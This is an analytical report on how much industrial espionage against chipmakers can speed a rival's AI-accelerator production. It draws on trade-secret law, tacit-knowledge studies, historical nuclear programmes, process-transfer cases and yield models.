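# Can stealing semiconductor secrets speed or slow a rival's progress in AI hardware?

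## What can be stolen and how progress in AI hardware is measured

An AI accelerator is a chip built to run the calculations of AI models. Examples include Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Huawei's Ascend chips. Making one takes a designer, a chip factory, a memory maker and a packaging plant. These usually belong to different companies, often in different countries, and each keeps much of its knowledge secret. Rivals try to obtain that knowledge by hacking, paying insiders and recruiting engineers. This knowledge matters more now that the United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, which has pushed Chinese firms to make their own. Whether a theft helps such a firm depends on which stage of production the stolen knowledge applies to and what the firm still lacks at the other stages.

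### From design to server

Design comes first. Engineers decide how the chip will divide up its calculations, describe the circuits in code, check that code in simulation and turn it into a layout, the geometric pattern that a factory will print on silicon. Nvidia leads this stage. Its Blackwell and Rubin chips dominate the 2026 market, according to TrendForce's *Global AI Server & Supply Chain Outlook 2026* (2026), and Google's TPU is ahead of the other chips that American cloud companies design for themselves. Three companies supply the design software, all of them based in the United States, according to a 2022 article on China's chip industry in the magazine Asterisk. A thief at this stage would want the circuit code, the layout and the test suites that show whether the circuits work correctly. ITIF's *Moore's Law Under Attack*, a 2021 report from a Washington think tank, put the cost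 of designing a chip at about $300 million for the 7 nm generation of manufacturing and almost $550 million for 5 nm.

The layout then goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a process node and has a name such as 7 nm or 5 nm, though the number no longer measures any one feature of the chip. The leading accelerators of 2025 were made on nodes between 3 and 5 nm. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Taiwan's TSMC controls about 90% of the world's manufacturing at advanced nodes. Each wafer, the disc of silicon that carries the chips, goes through many hundreds of steps in which machines lay down thin films, print patterns, etch material away and clean the surface. The process recipe lists those steps in order, with the machine, materials and settings for each.

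Factory data such as defect maps, measurement logs and notes on failed experiments are also worth stealing. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, notes in its guide to trade secrets that records of failure have competitive value because a rival who holds them can avoid repeating the same failures. A theft need not involve many documents. James reported in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (2026) that Taiwanese prosecutors accuse one former TSMC deputy manager of copying 21 documents.

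A recipe is of little use without machines that can carry it out. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial seller of EUV lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns. Other leading equipment makers include three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Equipment makers' secrets include engineering drawings, parts specifications, control software and calibration procedures. A thief with stolen drawings has more work left than one with a stolen recipe, because the thief must first build a working machine and then develop a manufacturing process on it.

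An accelerator draws its data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips beside the logic chip. DRAM, the main working memory of computers, is made differently enough from logic chips that a foundry's recipe gives a memory maker limited help. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together held 94% of the DRAM market in early 2020, according to ITIF. SK Hynix remains the largest HBM supplier in 2026, and demand for HBM more than doubles that year, according to TrendForce's *AI Server Industry Analysis-2Q26*. A thief could take the recipe for the DRAM itself, or the separate know-how for thinning, stacking and vertically connecting the chips.

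Packaging joins the logic chip and the memory on one base. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), is the standard for leading accelerators, and SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator & HBM Model* also tracks packaging work at Samsung, Intel, Amkor and ASE. The secrets here are bonding conditions, the wiring of the connecting layer, and data on how parts warp and crack. A packaging mistake can ruin logic and memory chips that already worked. Epoch AI estimates that the logic chip goes through the foundry about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before shipping.

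Manufacturers such as Quanta then build the accelerators into server racks. A working system also needs networking equipment, host processors, storage, cooling and power delivery. Epoch AI excludes all of these from its estimate of an accelerator's component costs. Circuit-board plans, firmware and cooling designs can leak from this stage, although a rival who can buy a server can learn a good deal by taking it apart.

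### Theft, lawful copying and the hiring problem

Most legal systems treat this kind of knowledge as a trade secret if it meets three conditions set out by WIPO. The information must not be generally known or readily available to people in the relevant business, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret, such as using confidentiality agreements and restricting access. Obtaining, disclosing or using such information by dishonest means is misappropriation, the legal term closest to "theft". In American law, the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) lists bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy among improper means, and expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent discovery.

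A company can acquire a rival's knowledge lawfully in several ways. It can buy a licence, and the owner may also teach it how to use the licensed technology. It can take apart a chip bought on the open market, though patents may stop it from selling a copy. Reverse engineering reveals much more about a chip's design than about the process used to make it, because a finished chip shows its structures and materials but contains no full record of the temperatures, timings and gas flows that produced them. The company can also buy chipmaking equipment, which embodies years of the vendor's research and often comes with the vendor's engineers to install it. Export controls can block that purchase, in which case the company can no longer choose it over theft.

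Hiring is the hardest of these to separate from theft. Engineers may generally take their skills and experience to a new employer, as WIPO explains, but secret information can qualify for protection even when it exists only in someone's memory. If an engineer has learned that a certain film peels when the chamber runs too hot, the former employer may call that a secret setting, the engineer may call it ordinary competence, and a court may have trouble deciding between them. Many jurisdictions prohibit or limit non-compete agreements, so employers cannot always use them to keep an engineer from joining a competitor. Proof of theft is also scarce because companies keep their use of stolen information confidential.

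A dispute over trade secrets can begin with a claim about likelihood. In November 2025 TSMC sued Lo Wei-jen, a former senior vice president who had joined Intel, and alleged a "high probability" that Lo uses or passes on its secrets, according to The Standard's *TSMC files lawsuit against former executive on security concerns*. The claim rests partly on a non-compete agreement. Intel denied the accusations (TechNode, 2025). *Taiwan Erases TSMC Executive From ITRI Website After He Joined Intel* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the authorities had begun seizing Lo's shares and real estate by July 2026.

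When knowledge would go to China, national security law also affects which hiring is legal. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a report on Chinese economic espionage, calls the movement of talent "a legitimate and even beneficial aspect of innovation", but also describes Chinese state-owned companies using consulting firms and American branches to hire people who hold trade secrets. Taiwan requires Chinese businesses to get a permit before operating there. It has opened 166 investigations into suspected evasion since 2020 and won at least 36 convictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan cracks down on tech businesses with illegal Chinese ownership*. BSS's *Taiwan probes 17 China-funded firms over high-tech talent poaching* (2026) describes a further round in which investigators searched 64 locations. The suspected offences are hidden ownership and unauthorised recruitment,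 so a firm could be guilty without having obtained any confidential documents. An engineer who moves lawfully may also bring more useful knowledge than stolen documents would. Conviction counts are therefore a poor measure of how much technology has been transferred.

### Three measures of progress

"Catching up" can refer to three different things, and a theft may move one of them without the others.

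The date of the first working chip is the easiest measure of progress to observe, since a competitor or a specialist laboratory can buy the chip and examine it. It is also the easiest to read too much into. In 2022, analysts found that a chip from SMIC, China's largest foundry, was just one generation behind the commercial state of the art. Asterisk called this a significant accomplishment but cautioned that it did not yet indicate full commercial-scale production.

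The date a rival reaches volume production at a bearable cost is a stricter test, and it usually matters more for AI because training and running large models takes thousands of accelerators. Cost depends heavily on yield, the share of chips on a finished wafer that work. If a wafer carries 60 large chips and only 12 work, each working chip costs as much as making five. Volume also depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have gained through practice and have not written down, or cannot. The bearable cost depends on who is paying. A commercial foundry has to earn back its investment, which ITIF put at around $20 billion for an average 5 nm factory in 2020, while a government that wants chips for its own purposes may accept losses for years.

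The third measure is the distance from the leaders, in years or in generations. ITIF says a leading-edge generation lasts two to four years before a newer one overtakes it, and in 2021 it judged Chinese chip firms to be usually two generations behind. Together, these figures imply a lag of four to eight years, so a generation is a coarse unit. Distance also depends on what the leaders do. In July 2020, Intel announced that its 7 nm process was at least a year late, and the delay brought every competitor closer to Intel without any effort of their own.

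Stealing a process recipe can narrow a rival's gap once without speeding up its later development. Suppose a rival is seven years behind and a theft lets it reach the next node two years sooner, leaving it five years behind. If it then has to develop the following node unaided, and does so more slowly than the leaders, the gap widens again. To keep catching up, the rival must either continue to obtain stolen knowledge or have learned enough from the first theft to speed up its own development.

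### The critical path

Saving time on one task makes a project finish earlier only if the other tasks were waiting for it. Project planners call the chain of tasks that sets the finishing date the critical path.

Suppose a company's design team needs two years and its process team needs five. Both start on the same day, and production can begin only when both have finished, which takes five years. Stealing a complete design would not make production begin any sooner, because the process work would still take five years. Stealing two years' worth of process work instead would let production begin after three years. The time saved in each case does not depend on how much the stolen files cost their owners to create.

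A bigger theft can save less time than the work it replaces. A company that skips four years of process work needs only one more year for the process, but it still needs two for the design, so it saves three years rather than four. The design is now the critical path, so a stolen design, which would have saved no time on its own, would save another year. Stealing both can therefore save more time than the two thefts would save separately.

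The example assumes that the two jobs run side by side, but in practice designers need the foundry's design rules before they can finish a layout. If they had to wait for the whole process to be ready, the project would take seven years, and a suitable stolen design could save up to two years.

Once production is running, the scarcest input also limits how many chips a country can ship. A country that can make enough logic chips for 100,000 accelerators a year, enough memory for 40,000 and enough packaging for 60,000 can ship only 40,000, even with a better logic process. Counts of finished chips do not show which input is scarce, so Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks logic, memory and packaging separately. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and of its high-bandwidth memory by value, but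 only about 12% of advanced logic production. It concluded that packaging and memory were the main limits on output that year. For a company with full access to TSMC, a better logic process would therefore have improved the stage with the most spare capacity. For a rival that export controls have cut off from TSMC, logic may be the scarcest input.

### What would have happened anyway

Even a theft on the critical path may have changed less than it seems. Suppose a company steals a process recipe in 2020 and reaches volume production in 2024. If it would otherwise have got there in 2026, the theft saved two years. If its own engineers were already on course for 2024, the theft saved no time. If it would never have succeeded alone, it reached production only because of the theft. The effect of the theft is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual).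 Nobody can observe the counterfactual, and the visible record is the same in all three cases.

Court records can establish that someone copied files and sometimes that a competitor used them, but a court does not need to work out when the competitor would have solved the problem by itself. The victim's research spending is no substitute for that estimate, because a second company may spend less to find a solution once it knows that one exists. Comparing firms that steal with those that don't would exaggerate the value of theft, because the firms best able to use stolen knowledge tend to have skilled engineers and money, which also makes them the most likely to have succeeded without it. Prosecuted cases may understate the value of theft, since they include people whom the police stopped before the information was of use to anyone, while the most successful thieves may never appear in court.

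Narrower comparisons give better estimates: the company's own pace before the theft, the time similar companies took without stealing, and the lawful routes open at the time. If a licence was on offer, for instance, the theft may have saved the company money but little time.

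## Why documents alone do not transfer a manufacturing process

A company that steals a process recipe still has to make it work with its own machines and staff. Scholars have studied this kind of problem for more than half a century, mostly in fields other than chipmaking. Their work helps explain why a thief with a complete set of files may still be years from production.

### What documents leave out

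The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist who wrote about the practice of science in mid-twentieth-century Britain. Dennis quotes his summary of it, "we can know more than we can tell", in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in the CIA's journal. Kimble retells one of Polanyi's examples in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*. A carpenter driving in a nail concentrates on the nail and is only dimly aware of the hammer. That awareness guides his hand, but he would struggle to write down what his hand is responding to.

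Polanyi also held that a document means nothing until a reader brings tacit knowledge to it. A chamber pressure or gas flow listed in a process recipe helps only someone who knows what the machine does at that setting and what the wafer should look like afterwards.

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure and that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. He interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped them. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. Yet several of the scientists had tried to build their first laser from written sources alone, including preprints and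 internal reports, and none had succeeded. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one.

Part of the explanation is that scientists withheld information. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article contains enough to prove you have done something but never enough to let anyone else do it. The laboratory's internal files, if stolen, might supply what the articles left out. Theft would help less with the other part of the explanation, which is that the inventors did not fully understand their own device and could not have written down everything that mattered. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, but the copy failed and the group gave up without finding out why.

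Collins described one such hidden detail years later in Physics Today's *Q&A*. The circuit diagram was correct, but it did not show that the length of the wire between the capacitor and the top electrode mattered. A builder working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which would make the wire too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had seen a working laser would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

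Written instructions can also make people careful about the wrong things. One British laboratory received equations for the shape of its laser's electrodes and the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it found impossible. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that a conversation between the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

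This evidence comes from a small number of laboratories and a simple device. Collins also found that a British defence laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version of the laser, so experienced groups could apparently work out a good deal for themselves. But the delay can be much longer. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) reported that Western scientists did not manage to repeat Russian measurements on sapphire until 1999, 20 years after they were made. He blamed missing tacit knowledge for at least part of the delay.

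### Stolen plans for the atomic bomb

The early nuclear weapons programmes are a closer parallel to industrial espionage, because one of them began with stolen plans. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, according to Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*. Soviet designers copied the bomb and tested their copy in 1949. Although Stalin gave the project top priority and it had some of the best physicists in Europe, the copy took slightly longer to make than the American original.

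The fullest account is a chapter by the same two sociologists in *Knowing Machines*, a book of MacKenzie's essays. In it, the Soviet project's leader, Yuli Khariton, recalls that his team had to repeat the Americans' calculations and experiments. Engineering caused more trouble than physics. The team had to learn to cast large, uniform blocks of high explosive and set them off at the same instant, and in 1948 the project brought in an experienced mechanical engineer to take charge of such work. The stolen plans did let the team pursue fewer alternatives at once than the Americans had, because it knew that the design worked.

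American officials have said that Pakistani engineers also needed several years to master a detailed bomb design that China gave them, even though the bomb had already been tested successfully. One official compared the design to a cookbook, which does not guarantee a cake on the first try.

It is debatable how much this proves, because all these countries also had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, which takes years in itself. MacKenzie therefore rules out saying how many months it takes to design a bomb. He also points out that the first tests outside the United States all seem to have succeeded, which is evidence against the idea that only people trained by the original team can design a working bomb. The Soviet Union took four years with Fuchs's documents, and might have taken longer without them. Dennis concludes that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more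 often at the start, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop.

Later steps in developing nuclear weapons seem to have been easier. Four countries are known to have followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs, and three did so faster than the Americans had. MacKenzie suggests that tacit knowledge may matter more for a country's first weapon than for later ones. If the same is true of chips, a stolen recipe would be worth more to a company that already runs a similar process than to a newcomer.

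### What the receiver must already know

The newcomer lacks what Cohen and Levinthal (1990) call absorptive capacity, a company's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. In *Absorptive Capacity*, they argue that this ability depends largely on what the company already knows about related subjects. They cite an experiment comparing two groups of students learning the programming language LISP. Those who already knew another language, Pascal, learned LISP much more effectively, partly because they understood the underlying concepts.

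A company builds absorptive capacity by doing its own research and by manufacturing, since people who run a production line are better at spotting which new information would improve it. Brief exposure is not enough, and neither is a handful of experts. Cohen and Levinthal describe "gatekeepers", employees who follow outside developments and translate them for their colleagues, but the translation does not help colleagues who lack the background. Absorptive capacity also builds on itself, so a company that fails to invest in a field early may later be unable to make sense of new developments in it.

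A stolen recipe probably saves the most time for a company that has enough experience to use it but hasn't yet solved many of the problems it covers. A company that has never run a chip factory would understand little of the recipe. One only a few months behind the victim would understand nearly all of it, but would already have solved most of those problems itself.

### The same problem in a fab

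Chipmaking involves far more hidden details than building a laboratory laser. According to *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023), nearly half of a chip's hundreds of manufacturing steps use plasma, an electrically charged gas, to etch away or deposit material. An engineer has to choose the pressure, power, gas flows, temperature and other settings for each of these steps. Ten settings with 20 possible values each would give about ten trillion combinations. A single test costs more than $1,000 for the wafer, machine time and microscopy, so engineers typically try only about a hundred combinations.

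A stolen recipe spares a rival the search for working settings, but those settings suit particular machines and wafers in a particular condition. For example, one step might etch a hole through an insulating film to reach the metal underneath. If the rival's film is slightly thicker than the owner's, the same etching time leaves the hole too shallow and the connection fails. Etching for longer may fix the depth but widen the hole, and then the next step, which fills the hole with metal, needs new settings too. Because changing one step can affect later ones, engineers cannot copy the steps one by one and expect the whole sequence to work.

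Machines of the same model also behave differently, because their sensors read slightly differently, parts wear, and residue builds up on the chamber walls. Engineers routinely have to adjust them until they give the same results, a job known as chamber matching. A rival that cannot buy the model named in the recipe has a bigger problem, because it must redesign the step for another machine and then recheck the steps around it. The DRAM recipe that South Korean prosecutors say reached the Chinese memory maker CXMT covered hundreds of steps, and its users would still have had to do this kind of work.

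Diagnosing faults also takes experience. A ring of dead chips around the edge of a wafer might come from uneven etching, a film that is too thin at the edge or a cleaning step that left particles behind. An engineer who has seen the pattern before knows which machine to check first, but a newcomer may have to test each possibility while the factory keeps producing faulty wafers or stands idle.

### How long willing transfers take

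An owner who wants a transfer to succeed hands over the files, says which machines to buy, trains the recipient's staff and answers their questions. A thief usually gets only part of this. Willing transfers therefore give a rough upper bound on what theft alone can achieve, provided the two recipients have similar staff and equipment. An established foundry might do more with stolen files than a start-up could with full cooperation. Owners may also be less open than they appear. Some of the scientists Collins interviewed answered visitors' questions truthfully but did not volunteer information the visitors hadn't asked for.

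Intel moves processes between factories using one of the best-known methods, called Copy Exactly. Its engineers develop a process at one site, and the production factories then copy everything that might affect the result, including machine models, settings, chemicals and even plumbing. They make exceptions only when copying is physically impossible or a change would bring an overwhelming benefit. Engineers compare measurements from the two sites at each stage and investigate any mismatch. Staff from the production factories also run the process at the development site before the transfer.

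Intel owned its recipes, employed the people who had written them, and could buy the same machines for every factory. It still found it safer to copy details from one factory to another, even when nobody knew whether they mattered, than to let each factory decide which ones did. A thief who has only the recipe cannot copy a factory this way, because the recipe does not describe all of it.

TSMC's first factory in Arizona shows how well a transfer can go when one company controls both the original factories and the new one. TSMC announced the project in May 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In July 2023 it postponed the start to 2025, saying there were too few skilled workers to install the equipment, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to help. It had also sent hundreds of newly hired American engineers to Taiwan for training. Volume production of 4 nm chips began in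 the last quarter of 2024, about four and a half years after the announcement. By then TSMC had been making chips of this family in Taiwan for more than four years.

The yield in Arizona was good from early on. Rick Cassidy, then head of TSMC's American business, said in October 2024 that the share of working chips there was about four percentage points higher than at comparable factories in Taiwan. A year later, Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer of Blackwell AI chips made in Arizona. So a fab on another continent can match the original if it has the same machines and plenty of people who have run the process before. Much of the four and a half years was spent on construction and installation, which stolen process files would not have shortened.

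Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, is closer to a newcomer. In December 2022 it agreed to develop 2 nm production with IBM, which had shown a 2 nm test chip the year before. Rapidus sent more than a hundred engineers to work with IBM's researchers in Albany, New York, and began building a factory in Hokkaido in September 2023. The pilot line started up in April 2025. In July 2025, about two years and seven months after the agreement, the company announced that it had made working 2 nm transistors. Its target for mass production was 2027, so the whole transfer would take roughly five years.

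IBM could teach Rapidus how to make the transistor, but it had sold its chip factories in 2015 and had never made 2 nm chips in volume. Rapidus therefore had to learn high-volume manufacturing itself or hire people who had learned it elsewhere. Anyone who stole files from a research laboratory would have the same problem, however complete the files were.

### Unwritten or impossible to write

Some economists think that people make too much of tacit knowledge. Cowan, David and Foray make this case in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000), and Kimble sets out their argument in detail. They distinguish three kinds of knowledge: what people have already put into words, what somebody could put into words but nobody has, and what nobody can express. They set the last kind aside as "not very interesting" and argue that much of what scholars call tacit is just unwritten,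 and that whether anyone writes it down depends on the costs and benefits.

They also describe how a group may know its manual, or "codebook", so well that its members never open it. An observer could easily mistake this for tacit knowledge. If a fab's engineers work like this, a thief who found the manual would learn more than studies such as Collins's would suggest.

Critics have replied that this treats skills too much like facts. Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, argue for separating knowledge about the world from skills and competence. An engineer can write down that a film peels above a certain temperature, but would find it harder to explain in writing how to recognise the early signs of peeling in a blurred microscope image.

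The economists' point matters for theft even if the critics are right about skills. Writing knowledge down costs money, and companies do it when they expect to use the result. A chipmaker that wants to run the same process in several factories, as with Copy Exactly, has a strong reason to record machine settings, maintenance routines and the history of every change. Those records make its own transfers easier, but they also give a thief more to steal. A company that runs one factory with a stable group of veterans has less reason to write things down, so it has less to lose in a data theft, although it depends more on those veterans staying.

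Stolen files lack any knowledge that nobody wrote down, whether or not someone could have written it down. They also tend to be written for readers who already know the factory. They refer to machines by internal names, to measurements taken in a certain way, and to steps that everyone there knows. The thief's engineers may be able to work out what these references mean, but only if they know enough about similar processes to make good guesses.

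### Hiring the people who know

If the missing knowledge is in people's heads, a company can often get it by hiring them. Of the twelve transfers of laser know-how that Collins mapped, four involved someone moving to another laboratory for a long period. Dennis gives an earlier example from the 1930s, when the physicist Merle Tuve wanted to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, in Washington. The inventor's group at Berkeley had published many papers on it, but Tuve still brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure his would work. SMIC, the Chinese foundry, recruited engineers from TSMC on a much larger scale.

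Britain's atomic bomb project shows where hiring can fall short. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, some in central roles. When Britain started its own project in 1947, they wrote a working manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the Americans' work. The project still took five years, longer than either the American original or the Soviet copy. Missing know-how caused much of the delay, though Britain also had fewer resources for producing plutonium, and other government bodies were slow to release skilled staff. None of the veterans knew how to make crucibles that could withstand molten plutonium. They knew the design of the explosive charges well, but the castings shrank unevenly, and the team had to fill the gaps with PVC tape.

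The veterans had each seen only part of the work. A fab has the same problem because it divides its process among specialists in lithography, etching, deposition, cleaning, measurement and process integration. Even a brilliant etching engineer does not bring what the person who ran the cleaning steps knows. A company that wants the whole process has to recruit a group that covers it, or someone senior enough to know who the right people are. Cohen and Levinthal count this knowledge of who knows what as part of a company's absorptive capacity.

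New arrivals then have to teach their colleagues, which takes time. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) presents a theoretical model of how skills pass between generations of workers. In the model, experts' time is the bottleneck because each expert can work closely with only a few novices. If a company hires ten experts and each can train three people in two years, it has 40 experts after two years and 160 after four, assuming that nobody leaves and that every trainee becomes as good as the teacher. Hired people can therefore pass on skills that documents cannot, but a small group of them needs years to staff a large factory.

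A company gains more from a rival's documents if it also hires the rival's engineers. The documents record exact settings that the engineers may not remember, and the engineers can explain why those settings matter, which the documents leave out. British scientists left their written records at Los Alamos and had to repeat experiments because they no longer had the detailed numbers. Khariton's team had the documents but no one who had worked at Los Alamos. A company with both the documents and the engineers can avoid many of the problems these two programmes had.

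### Data and AI in place of experience

A thief with enough stolen factory data might not need experienced engineers, because AI might find the patterns that the engineers know from experience. Machinery has replaced skill before. Dennis describes how the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine that does it. But MacKenzie found that a lack of skilled people still hampered Iraq's nuclear programme, even though Iraq bought a great deal of specialised equipment for it in the 1980s.

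Data on chipmaking processes are expensive to collect because every test uses up a wafer and machine time. AI is easier to use in chip design, where software can check many results without making anything. Semiconductor Engineering's *Balancing AI and Engineering Expertise in the Fab* adds that clean data are scarce for each new stack of materials on the wafer, so a model may memorise the few results it has.

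In 2023, Kanarik and colleagues at the equipment maker Lam Research measured how much experience was worth. They ran a contest on a simulated version of one manufacturing step, the etching of a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. Players submitted settings, saw the resulting shape and tried again until it met the target. Each set of settings cost a notional $1,000, and each batch of tests cost another $1,000. A random choice of settings had a 0.003% chance of meeting the target.

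Six process engineers with doctorates took part, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. The best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000. Senior engineers spent about half as much as junior ones for the same amount of progress. The study compared them with three Bayesian optimisation algorithms, which build a statistical model from the results so far and use it to choose the next test. The algorithms had no prior knowledge of the process built in. Each ran 100 times, and only 13 of the 300 attempts reached the target for less than the best engineer had spent. One losing attempt was allowed to run to the end and cost $739,000.

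The researchers then gave the algorithms the data from the engineer's early tests, along with the range of settings the engineer considered sensible, and let them finish the job. With only a little of the data, the algorithms still failed to beat the engineer more than half the time. With more of it, the best algorithm reached the target at a median total cost of $52,000, half of what the engineer had spent alone. Handing over even later raised the cost again, because the engineer's last experiments cost money but added little useful information.

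| Who chose the settings | Cost to reach the target |
|---|---|
| Best senior engineer | $105,000 |
| Algorithm alone, one run allowed to finish | $739,000 |
| Engineer first, then the best algorithm | $52,000 (median) |

Handing expert data to an algorithm is close to what a data thief would do, although the study was not about theft. A thief would spend less than $52,000, because that figure includes the engineer's experiments, which the victim would already have paid for. The range of sensible settings is valuable too. Within it, a random choice had a 0.27% chance of success, 90 times the chance without it, and someone guessing inside that range would have beaten the engineer's cost about 13% of the time. A thief could work out such a range from the owner's old test records without understanding why the owner had avoided everything outside it.

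These figures probably do not apply directly to a real factory, because the simulation covered only one step out of hundreds and left out the random variation of real wafers and machines. The engineer's data also came from the same simulated machine that the algorithm later used, whereas stolen data come from someone else's machine. Tuning single steps may also be a fairly small part of the total cost. Even 500 steps at $105,000 each would cost about $53 million, compared with ITIF's figure of roughly $20 billion for an average 5 nm factory. Much of the remaining effort goes into getting the steps to work together at a good yield.

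The algorithms of 2023 are also a poor guide to what AI can do in 2026, because they started with no information about plasma or silicon. Current general-purpose models are trained on much of published science and engineering, so they can propose a plausible starting range, which was the engineer's main contribution in the contest. That makes a published recipe or textbook more useful to a newcomer than it was in 2023. But the models do not reveal a leading fab's unpublished settings, so stolen data still have value.

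Specialised tools have also improved. *EPreNet*, a later paper on a neural network that predicts the shape of etched features, describes other work that uses deep learning to tune settings and detect machine drift. One model it cites predicts how far an etched pattern will deviate from its intended size, with an average relative error below 15%. Most of these models cover only key parameters. They can reduce the number of test wafers, but engineers still have to check the predictions on real wafers.

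AI can also turn experience into rules that people can write down. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* reports an experiment in which an algorithm optimised the growth of thin films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor, by varying four settings. Researchers drew a general rule from the results and tested whether a person could use it without machine learning. The person adjusted one setting at a time and, after 58 runs, nearly matched the algorithm's best film. This was one film in a research laboratory, far from a full production process, but it suggests that fabs which use AI this way will have more of their know-how in files that a thief can steal.

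The value of stolen factory data depends on what they record. Final recipes give a starting point, and failed experiments rule out some approaches. Sensor logs paired with measurements of the finished wafers would let a thief fit an empirical model of the process. *Advancements and challenges in inverse lithography technology* reports that manufacturers already use this kind of model widely because it works without a full understanding of the physics. Repair histories may be the most valuable, since they link faults to their causes and so capture some of what an experienced engineer knows about diagnosis.

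All of this describes the victim's machines, so the thief has to adapt it, and algorithms are good at that task. Kanarik and colleagues expected algorithms to have their greatest advantage over engineers where a process only needs retuning, as when it moves to another machine. A company with a stolen recipe and similar equipment is in roughly that position, and AI probably makes the recipe more valuable to it than it would have been ten years ago. If the company's equipment is very different, the stolen data are less useful for predicting how the new machine will behave, and the company has to run more of its own wafers to find out, at more than $1,000 a test.

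## How yield limits what a stolen process is worth

Even if a company gets a stolen process running on its own machines, few of its chips may work. With AI accelerators, a good process can produce more than ten times as many working chips from the same wafers as a mediocre one. A theft that leads to a first working chip may therefore add very little to the number of chips the company can make. Simple arithmetic gives the size of this gap and a rough idea of how many months a stolen recipe can save in closing it.

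### Why large chips suffer most

A particle of dust or a pinhole in an insulating film can ruin a circuit anywhere on the wafer. Engineers measure such flaws by defect density, D, the average number of defects per square centimetre that ruin a chip. A chip with an area of A square centimetres has A × D of these defects on average and works only if it has none.

To find the chance of that, imagine dividing the chip into n tiny squares, each with a chance of A × D / n of containing a defect. The chance that every square is clean is (1 − A × D / n) multiplied by itself n times. As n grows, the result approaches

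Y = exp(−A × D)

where Y is the yield and exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Leachman (2014), in *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, a set of university course notes, derives the same formula.

Reducing the defect density from 0.5 to 0.1 per cm² raises the yield of a 1 cm² phone chip from about 61% to about 90%, and that of an 8 cm² accelerator from about 2% to about 45%. The accelerator is close to the largest chip that a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure. *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for systems made of several chips, gives that limit as 8.58 cm².

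Lowering the defect density from 0.5 to 0.1 produces about 1.5 times as many working phone chips and about 25 times as many working accelerators. On a wafer that carries 60 accelerators, the number of working ones rises from about one to about 27. A stolen process good enough for phone chips may be nearly useless for accelerators, so a rival's success with a phone chip is weak evidence that it can make accelerators in quantity.

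The simple formula assumes that defects land independently of one another. In real factories they tend to cluster, and several defects on one chip still kill only one chip, which leaves more of the others clean. The simple formula is therefore too gloomy about large chips, and *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* calls its predictions for them "badly pessimistic". Engineers often use the negative binomial formula instead:

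Y = (1 + A × D / α)^(−α)

A low value of α, the cluster parameter, means that defects are strongly clustered. When α is about 10 or more, the results are almost the same as the simple formula's. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Yield Modeling* (2008) gives 1.5 to 2 as typical for memory chips and microprocessors. With α at 2, the accelerator yields 11% at a defect density of 0.5 and 51% at 0.1, so the cleaner process produces 4.6 times as many working chips, compared with 25 times under the simple formula. Anyone estimating what a theft was worth to a particular factory would need to know how its defects cluster, and factories rarely publish that.

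### Designing around defects

A company with a poor process can also redesign the chip to tolerate defects. Accelerators repeat the same processing core many times, so a designer can include more cores than the product needs and let the factory switch off the broken ones. Suppose an 8 cm² chip has 16 equal cores and the company can sell it if any 14 of them work. With randomly scattered defects, 28% of the chips can be sold at a density of 0.5 defects per cm², and 96% at 0.1. This example overstates the benefit because it treats the whole chip as cores, when a defect in the shared wiring would still ruin the chip. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) models yield in more detail, calculating it for each module of the chip and allowing for clustered defects.

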